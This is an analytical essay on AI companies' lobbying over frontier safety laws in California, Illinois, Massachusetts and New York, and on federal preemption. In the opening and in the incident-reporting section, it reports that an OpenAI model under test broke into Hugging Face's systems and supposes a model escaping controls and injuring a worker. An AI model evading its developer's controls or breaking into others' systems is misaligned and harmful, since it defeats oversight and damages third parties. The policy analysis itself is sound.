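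OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, since SB 53 did not require it to. Under the law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires a full catastrophe. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model uses it to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators in 2025 limited some of these categories to cases of actual harm to address opponents' concerns.

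On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the law. It proposed three duties:

1. Developers would monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.
2. They would strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.
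3. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development and accessed, altered or destroyed protected material, the developer would promptly notify that organisation in writing. Lehane described this request in September.

Constantin wrote that no other major AI laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law. But the legislature's session was due to end ten days later, so legislators were unlikely to pass the changes OpenAI had requested until at least 2027.

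OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez and Constantin both report that it fought the bill in 2025. The committee's analysis does not list OpenAI on either side. But in OpenAI's letter to Newsom a month before that analysis, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code, so under this proposal the state's rules would have added little to its obligations. OpenAI has supported the law since at least June 2026, when it endorsed it in a policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), but it did not support the bill while it was pending.

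OpenAI would have to meet the new duties, but it had already paid for much of what they would require. After the break-in, it improved its monitoring and isolation of models and paused some work on its Astra model until stronger controls were in place. OpenAI said publicly that such measures had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A law would make competitors spend similar sums, so the request is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a duty it does not already perform.

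Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal would push costs onto "smaller upstarts". They would need staff, monitoring technology and review committees, and the expense could create a "moat" that protected established companies. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

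A company may also want regulation to bind its competitors without wanting to drive them out. Anthropic told California legislators that, without SB 53, laboratories might have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". This is a reasonable argument for regulation, although it relies on raising competitors' costs, the effect that worries Kimura. The argument succeeds if the safeguards prevent enough harm to justify those costs.

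### Whether safety laws keep rivals out

SB 53 exempts most of the companies Kimura was worried about. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while the bill was pending, and both OpenAI and Anthropic argued for sparing small developers.

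Dario Amodei cited this exemption in October 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Amodei replied in a public statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. The exemption is the better argument, because the start-ups that buy access to Claude are mostly not the ones that would train a competing model. Anthropic could in principle help its customers while shutting out potential competitors.

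The objections to the exemption came from opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small firms can build powerful models. Experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 had given the same warning, and it is a fair one if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. A suspicious reader could still see the business groups' objection as an attempt to load costs onto smaller competitors.

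The exemption does not help a company that has just outgrown it. Suppose that monitoring costs $10 million a year regardless of a developer's size. That is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion, so the smaller company spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue. The real difference is probably smaller, because OpenAI says its safeguards also need a meaningful amount of computing power, and a company that trains more models would need more of it. Ten million dollars is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. At that cost, compliance might slow a growing challenger but is unlikely to determine which companies can compete.

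Later laws could change that by adding heavier duties or lowering the thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. If a large company lobbied to bring smaller firms under the heaviest duties, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than its support for the present law.

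The effect on open-weight models depends on when a duty applies. Duties that continue after release are especially hard on developers of these models, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI's August request covers training and testing, when they have as much control as other developers. SB 53's security provisions also cover only unreleased weights. Lehane wrote in September that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

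SB 1047 would have been harder on open models, as Meta complained at the time. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though a company that wanted to use regulation against open competitors had good reason to support it.

### How the two suspicions differ

Critics who make the main charge, that companies call for regulation only to look responsible, expect a company to turn against bills that would bind it. Others suspect capture. They think the company wants regulation to hold back competitors, so they expect it to support such bills until they pass, provided that the bills would hurt others more.

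| Situation | A company avoiding binding rules | A company using rules against rivals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding bill is close to passing | Opposes it | Supports it if rivals would lose more | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; Musk endorsed it |
| A bill exempts small developers | Has no reason to object | Tries to narrow the exemption | OpenAI and Anthropic favoured exemptions |
| A rule would require what the company already does | Tolerates it | Campaigns for it | Anthropic endorsed SB 53; OpenAI asked for monitoring duties |

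OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the main charge and is hard to explain as capture. Its request in August 2026 doesn't fit that charge, since a company that merely wanted to avoid rules would not have asked for more. Capture could explain the request, but so could genuine alarm at what its models had done to Hugging Face. A duty that cost OpenAI more than its competitors would distinguish between the two explanations. If legislators added large fines for developers whose models break into other organisations' systems, for example, an alarmed company could accept them, while one looking for an advantage would try to have them removed. OpenAI could also show that it meant the request by lobbying for it in 2027, when the legislature has time to pass it.

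## Backing one bill while resisting another: Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI supported two Illinois bills on frontier AI and then objected to the most demanding part of a Massachusetts bill. It can truthfully say that it backs state regulation, and it can cite the bills it supports as a reason for legislators to drop what it objects to. This makes its position harder to judge than its plain opposition to SB 1047.

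### Preference and substitution

Substitution means supporting a milder rule to prevent a stricter one on the same subject. Suppose a city is considering kitchen inspections, and a restaurant chain proposes that each restaurant publish its own hygiene rules instead. The chain would make the same proposal whether it believed that inspections waste money or just didn't want inspectors in its kitchens.

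A preference for the milder rule is fair if the company can say what is wrong with the extra duty and the milder rule still deals with much of the danger. It looks more like substitution if the milder rule requires only what the company already does, or if the company takes an interest in it only once the stricter rule might pass. Later conduct is also evidence. If the chain stops lobbying for published hygiene rules as soon as the city gives up on inspections, it probably never much wanted the rules.

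### SB 3444 and its liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. SB 1047 had covered only models that exceeded both thresholds.

The bill would have shielded these developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield didn't cover smaller disasters, so victims' families could still have sued a developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack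 that killed 99 people and did little other damage, but the developer could have been immune if the attack had killed 100.

To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum standard for either. The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but would not have lost the shield merely for breaking it afterwards. It could skip both documents if it did not reasonably expect a new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

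SB 3444 did not order anyone to publish anything. A developer that published nothing would have lost the shield but faced no fine.

A shield of this kind can improve safety if companies must do something demanding to earn it. Two law professors cited in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) thought this one required too little of companies. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its state of mind typically does not affect its liability. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

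OpenAI nevertheless backed the bill. Testifying for the company, Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduced the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument is a reason for a careless developer to escape liability for a catastrophe. The shield was also hard to reconcile with Altman's assurance to Senator Graham in 2023 that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm.

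Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that good transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He overstated the bill's protection, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required published safety and child protection plans, set up incident reporting and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child.

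In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said the company had testified for the bill because of something else the bill contributed.

This explanation is weak because, without the shield, the bill would mostly have described two documents that nobody had to publish. OpenAI may have hoped that legislators would make the conditions mandatory, but Radice had praised the bill's approach in April without objecting to the shield. The company also lost little by changing its position, since experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. It stalled in committee in May.

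OpenAI's support for SB 3444 would count as substitution if the company had used the bill to block SB 3261. That is only a suspicion, because OpenAI does not seem to have opposed SB 3261 publicly.

### SB 315 and the yearly audit

By mid-May Illinois senators had turned to SB 315, which they wrote after private discussions that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier sponsored a Senate version of a stricter House bill, HB 4705. She said she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of large frontier developers with child protection plans for chatbots. Anthropic had supported that bill too.

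SB 315's yearly audit applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It checks them only against "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), but it can expose a company that promises certain tests and then skips them.

The companies that accepted the audit requirement made a real concession. New York legislators had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, TechNet, the trade association that had opposed SB 1047, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Dougherty reported.

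OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 while it could still fail. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, announced the company's support on 13 May, and an Anthropic lobbyist told the Senate Executive Committee that his company supported the bill too. The timing makes these endorsements fairly good evidence of real support, although both companies had taken part in the discussions that shaped the bill and could expect to find it tolerable.

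Later amendments addressed concerns raised by Anthropic and others. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits under the act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

For OpenAI, SB 315 was a clear advance on SB 3444, because the company accepted an outside check and possible fines without getting a liability shield in return. For Anthropic, it was a step down from HB 4705, but accepting the compromise was not substitution because the company kept asking for more. Terms.Law (2026) described Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last.

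### The two checks in the Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts was next. The state Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment offered on 23 July, sets out a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois and a separate evaluation of the models themselves.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the company followed its safety framework and made the required disclosures | Much the same | How dangerous the models are, and whether the company's own risk report is sound |
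| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Earliest start | January 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Supported it | Supports it | Supports it |
| OpenAI | Supported it | Says it supports it | Objects |

The evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and to unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, including any increase in risk from models that can automate AI research. The company would have to update its risk report every 180 days. The evaluators would say whether they disagreed with the report and publish a version of their findings.

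The company could pay its evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results, and the evaluators could not depend on the company financially. To protect its secrets, the company could require them to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state could not use an evaluation's findings to halt AI development. The amendment also does not make a company wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The evaluation would work mainly through publicity, because an outside expert could tell the public that a company had understated a danger.

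### What OpenAI supported and what it opposed

On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts". Days earlier, PYMNTS had reported that the company opposed the bill's AI provisions. The bill's two checks, an independent audit and an independent model evaluation, explain the apparent contradiction. Illinois requires the audit but not the evaluation. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois when it wrote to the negotiators and to State Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*.

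Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy and partnerships, made the same distinction. He told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

Lehane's statement was therefore accurate but could easily mislead. A reader unaware of the two checks would assume that OpenAI supported the part that made the bill unusual. In discussing California's SB 813, the same post did say that OpenAI preferred technical assessments to be a federal requirement, but it did not mention the objection in Massachusetts.

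OpenAI argued that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators fear. The bill does not tie releases to evaluations, so any delay would be indirect, for example if engineers were busy helping the evaluators. Such delays could be significant if they happened every four months. Fowler also warned of "confusion" from inconsistent rules, but a company could undergo the Massachusetts evaluations without breaking the Illinois law, so the differences would mean extra work but no conflict.

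In July Lehane had written that states should not "conduct highly technical reviews", which he thought federal experts could do better because they had more resources and access to classified systems. But Massachusetts would leave the reviews to outside specialists, and the attorney general would set standards for their qualifications. Lehane made a better argument in September, that the country needs consistent rules on who may see highly sensitive information about these models.

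OpenAI's request that Massachusetts copy Illinois shows some signs of substitution. The company must undergo the Illinois audit anyway, so a second law with the same requirement would add little to its work. It also sent its letters after the Senate passed the stricter text. But OpenAI identified the duty it disliked, gave reasons and said it would accept technical assessments under federal law. If it supports a federal bill that makes them mandatory, its position on Massachusetts will look more like a fair preference.

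The objection is harder to defend after Lehane's September call for states to "raise the bar" and his promise to support imperfect proposals. Massachusetts was an obvious place to start, but OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn its objection. It instead endorsed California's SB 813, which has since become law but leaves audits voluntary. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a company that chooses an audit can cite it if someone later sues over harm from its AI.

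### Testing the objections

Whether legislators could resolve OpenAI's objection to the evaluations depends on which of its reasons matters most. If the problem is frequency, they could require evaluations every 180 days, to match the companies' own risk reports. If it is security, they could set stricter rules for evaluators. But if OpenAI thinks that no state should require technical assessments, legislators could satisfy it only by removing the requirement. OpenAI's support for SB 315 does not show which reason matters most, because that bill never contained this requirement.

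According to Drecksler, Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, which would leave both the results and compliance uncertain. The objection is more specific than Google's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would make California unattractive to AI companies, and it is partly right. Evaluations could begin in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to draw up a plan for evaluator standards. Those standards would cover evaluators' qualifications, not the tests they use. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

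Legislators could address much of Google's objection by delaying the evaluations until standards were ready. Its objection about compliance is weaker, because a company would have to hire independent evaluators, give them access and answer their questions, but would not have to pass a test. Even so, two competent evaluators might disagree about the same model, and a mistaken public report could damage a company's reputation.

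Anthropic's objection to SB 3444 does well on the test of being specific, curable and followed by support. The company identified the shield as the problem, legislators could have removed it and added real duties, and Anthropic then backed SB 315, which had duties and no shield. The test doesn't apply in Massachusetts, where Anthropic had no objection. According to Ryan, the company called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", although the bill would make it open its most capable models to outsiders. This praise is fairly good evidence that Anthropic would accept the duty, but the evidence would be stronger if the bill were more likely to pass.

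### An uncertain bill and a divided industry

The Senate approved the bill just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version, which had passed 148 to 2, contained no rules on frontier AI, and neither did Governor Maura Healey's original proposal. Six negotiators, including Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been working on a compromise since 30 July.

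The House and Senate had still not agreed on a final version by 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The bill will die unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027.

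The negotiators cannot learn much by asking what "the industry" wants. OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival Illinois bills in April, then in May both supported an audit that TechNet opposed. By August, OpenAI had sided with Google against Anthropic. At each stage, it would have been wrong about at least one of these companies to say that the industry welcomes regulation, or that it blocks regulation.

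The disagreements are useful to legislators, who have good reason to ask a company for details when it calls a duty unworkable and a competitor subject to the same duty supports it. Anthropic's support for a duty, for example, makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to argue that no frontier company could comply. It does not prove that the duty is sensible, since Anthropic may find evaluations easier to accommodate than OpenAI does, or may gain more from a reputation for caution.

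## The harmonization defence: many state laws or one standard

When OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy the Illinois audit and leave out the model evaluations, it warned that inconsistent state rules would cause confusion. It had used a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, when it told Wiener that it preferred federal policy to a patchwork of state laws. A company that argues this way can support regulation in general and still oppose a state's bill, because its complaint is about having to follow many sets of rules at once. The defence has three premises:

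1. Differences between state laws cost companies money without making anyone safer.
2. These costs are large.
3. Opposing a state bill is a reasonable way to avoid them.

### How much the enacted laws differ

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

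| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
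| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, plus a share of the running costs | Every year, plus a fee |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The core of the three laws is almost identical. Each defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the same ten topics, from testing thresholds to the company's internal use of its own models. In the clause-by-clause chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck (2026) noted that California requires a developer to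 describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" them, and thought the difference might not matter in practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore write one framework, in the detail New York requires, and publish it for all three states.

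Most commentators have stressed the laws' similarity. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, said they appeared to be an "intentionally coordinated set". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the two states' differences "minor but meaningful" but thought the convergence mattered more. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandatory transparency, which all three laws share, "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, treated New York's law as "another unique" state standard, partly because of its 72-hour deadline.

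Some differences between the state laws are wasteful. New York and Illinois want much the same information about who owns a developer, but on different schedules, and it is hard to see how the mismatch protects anyone. The Illinois audit requirement, however, is a difference only because California and New York require less, and repealing it would remove an outside check on whether companies follow their own plans. The same is true of whistleblower protection, which New York's law lacks. The first premise therefore holds for some of the paperwork, but would apply to the audit only if audits were useless.

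### One incident under all three laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a model being tested by a large developer escapes its controls, breaks into a factory's computer system and starts a machine that breaks a worker's arm. All three laws treat a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's engineers find records that give them good reason to believe their model was responsible. They confirm it on Wednesday.

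| Deadline | Who must receive a report | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Only if the developer knows by Monday morning that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The developer had grounds for a reasonable belief on Monday |
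| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The developer had grounds for a reasonable belief on Monday |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer "discovered" the incident on Monday; if it did so on Wednesday, the deadline is 18 March |

Reports to the three states include the same four things: the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer could write one short report and send it to all four offices by Thursday morning. In this example, it does not have to break one law to obey another.

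A 72-hour reporting deadline is a burden, as Anthropic argued over SB 1047. But a single national law with the same deadline would impose the same burden, so the burden is a reason to lengthen the deadline rather than to have fewer laws.

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the gap that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face exposed. If the model had copied the factory's files without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have had to report it to any of the three states.

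### What the differences cost

Critics of the state laws have seldom estimated what compliance would cost. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, for example, warns that SB 53 could "impose heavy compliance burdens" but gives no figure. In a better-known estimate from 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated that separate privacy laws in all fifty states could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. It scaled up from earlier estimates of what such laws cost. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws, because privacy laws affect a vast number of businesses that hold customer data, while only a few companies train frontier models.

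The cost also depends on how similar the laws are. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $1 million a year on staff and legal advice to comply with one state's law. Fifty unrelated laws would cost it $50 million a year, about a tenth of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. But if each later state copied the first and added only $100,000 of filing work, the total would be about $6 million. The three existing laws are much closer to copies than to unrelated laws, although the Illinois audit will require more than filing work.

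The second premise is therefore weak as a description of the present, but more plausible as a warning about the future. New York's new office can write its own rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so the state's law could diverge from the others without another vote in the legislature. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, suggested in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that aligning New York's law with California's might make it somewhat easier to operate in several states. The firm evidently thought the earlier differences would have caused its clients some trouble.

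### How OpenAI's reverse federalism developed

OpenAI's idea of harmonization has changed. In August 2025, it meant that California would defer to rules written elsewhere. According to the Korean news report *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (김, 2026), Lehane wrote a letter that month asking California to accept EU or federal commitments and arguing against any AI law that might drive start-ups out of the state.

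By the summer of 2026, OpenAI favoured reverse federalism, in which states would write matching rules and Congress would adopt them later. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarised the company's 2 June federal blueprint as a plan to put the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

In July Lehane said every state law should require reports of serious incidents, independent audits, and a safety framework with published risk assessments. Neither California nor New York requires audits, so both would have to strengthen their laws to match his list.

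Lehane also warned against adding much else. He accepted that legislators often need extra provisions to win votes, but thought that adding them without discipline would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork that regulators would struggle to enforce. He worried that this would take resources away from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

This advice discourages good additions as well as bad ones. Illinois legislators added an audit requirement to SB 315 that neither of the earlier laws contained. If they had kept to the existing template, Lehane would have had no such requirement to recommend to other states.

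OpenAI departed from the template in August 2026, when it asked California to impose monitoring and security duties that no other state imposed. It later said that harmonization does not mean freezing requirements. That makes its position more coherent, since states could raise a common standard together. But some state usually has to go first, and its law will differ from the others until they catch up. OpenAI supported such a difference in California, where it had proposed the duties, but resisted one that senators had proposed in Massachusetts.

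OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that sought federal preemption while Lehane praised state action. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that the constant was "who holds the pen". This explanation fits OpenAI's conduct in California and Massachusetts but fits less well in Illinois, where OpenAI accepted the audit, although it had helped to shape the bill. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, described OpenAI negotiating over another state law that could set a national standard for chatbots. That law is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

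### Whether convergence raises standards or lowers them

New York's experience supports the fear that states will settle for the standard set by the first state to legislate. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* put the bill's maximum fines at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature brought the text into line with California's, they removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level.

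The alignment weakened only some parts of the bill. The original covered only models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the final law dropped the cost condition. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline and gained a registration scheme that California lacks. Illinois then adopted both and added the audit.

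It is also unclear whether the stricter New York bill could have become law. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that Hochul made the amendments a condition of approving the bill. It describes New York's quick alignment as an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. If Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the bill, aligning with California gave New York a milder law instead of none.

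So far, states have adopted the core of California's law with modest additions, while the boldest provisions have been dropped. A shared standard may be harder to update once many states have adopted it. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that lawmakers should revise their definition of a frontier model as the technology changes. If only one of the three states revises the shared 10²⁶ threshold, companies will face different definitions, but if each state waits for the others, the old definition will remain in force. OpenAI's proposal to make developers notify the victims of a break-in raises the same problem, because adopting it would improve California's law but make it less like the others.

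### The attempts to stop state laws altogether

The federal campaign against state AI laws in 2025 was mostly an attempt to remove the laws rather than harmonize them (make them alike). Removing them leaves companies with fewer duties.

House Republicans added the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill in May 2025. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it would not have replaced the suspended laws with federal safety duties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate and tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

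Large technology companies were among its backers. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to give companies relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Altman told senators in May that it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules.

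Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Congress to take away their states' powers. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with some exceptions, but Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought it would still leave children and artists unprotected. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

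Anthropic was the most prominent frontier company to oppose the moratorium. In a New York Times essay in June, Dario Amodei called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology. He argued that a freeze without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Amodei wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. He added that this federal standard could then supersede state laws, so he was open to a single standard but objected to freezing state laws without one.

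Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A photograph published with *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks beside him at the signing. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. This one relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of reduced broadband funding, as IAPP explained. It also directed officials to draft a national framework for Congress to consider, but put no safety duties on developers in the meantime.

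The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In June 2026 Levy reported that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled, though legislators had moved from broad bills to more targeted ones. That month the White House and Congress were discussing a deal that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for support for child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Nobody had yet published a text of the deal. If such a deal covered frontier safety laws, it would not harmonize them, because it would trade them for rules on a different subject.

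### Preempting state law with nothing

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has objected to Congress preempting state laws without supplying rules of its own. Defenders of preemption reply that fifty separate sets of rules would hurt small firms most, because fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their revenue.

The reply is right about how fixed costs work, but it doesn't rebut Brundage's argument, because one federal standard would also spare small firms from fifty regimes while leaving some rules in force. The reply is also weaker for frontier safety than for other subjects. The three states' laws exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, and a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model normally has no duties under them. State rules on hiring software or chatbots can apply to many more small businesses. The 2025 moratorium would have covered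 those rules too, so the small-firm argument was a better reason for limiting some state laws than for suspending nearly all of them.

One test of whether a company wants uniform rules or fewer duties is whether it would accept the strictest existing rule everywhere. OpenAI does well on audits, since Lehane recommended the Illinois requirement to every state, but worse on the Massachusetts evaluations. It would object to state governments requiring technical reviews even if all fifty states required identical evaluations, so inconsistency is not its only reason for opposing them.

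### Whether opposing a bill is a reasonable remedy

The third premise also depends on a company's alternatives. It can ask legislators to copy another state's wording, which is how New York's law came to resemble California's, or to accept compliance with equivalent rules. New York's new office may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if they send the state a copy. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules for its whole act, as long as those rules include independent audits. Such clauses reduce duplicate work without removing anyone's protection.

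Opposition is more reasonable when legislators refuse such changes, or when a bill would make it impossible to obey two states at once. Neither was true of SB 1047. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, no other state had a frontier safety law, so the patchwork of state laws was still only a prediction. A company that feared dozens of conflicting laws had especially good reason to help write the first one, because other states were likely to copy it, as New York and Illinois later copied SB 53.

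## The federal defence: whether Congress is the right place and whether companies back its bills

A company that thinks states should not regulate frontier safety would object to state laws even if all fifty were identical. OpenAI made this kind of argument to Wiener in 2024, when it told him that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. This defence works only if the federal government is better placed than the states to make the rules and the company actually wants it to make them.

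### The case for federal rules

To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which information is hard to find and would make a real difference. The federal government classifies much of that information. Intelligence agencies also know more than any state office about how foreign hackers work, and therefore about how much a model would help those hackers. Few state employees have the necessary clearances or expertise. A company could therefore want regulation and still oppose a state bill because it expects the state to regulate badly.

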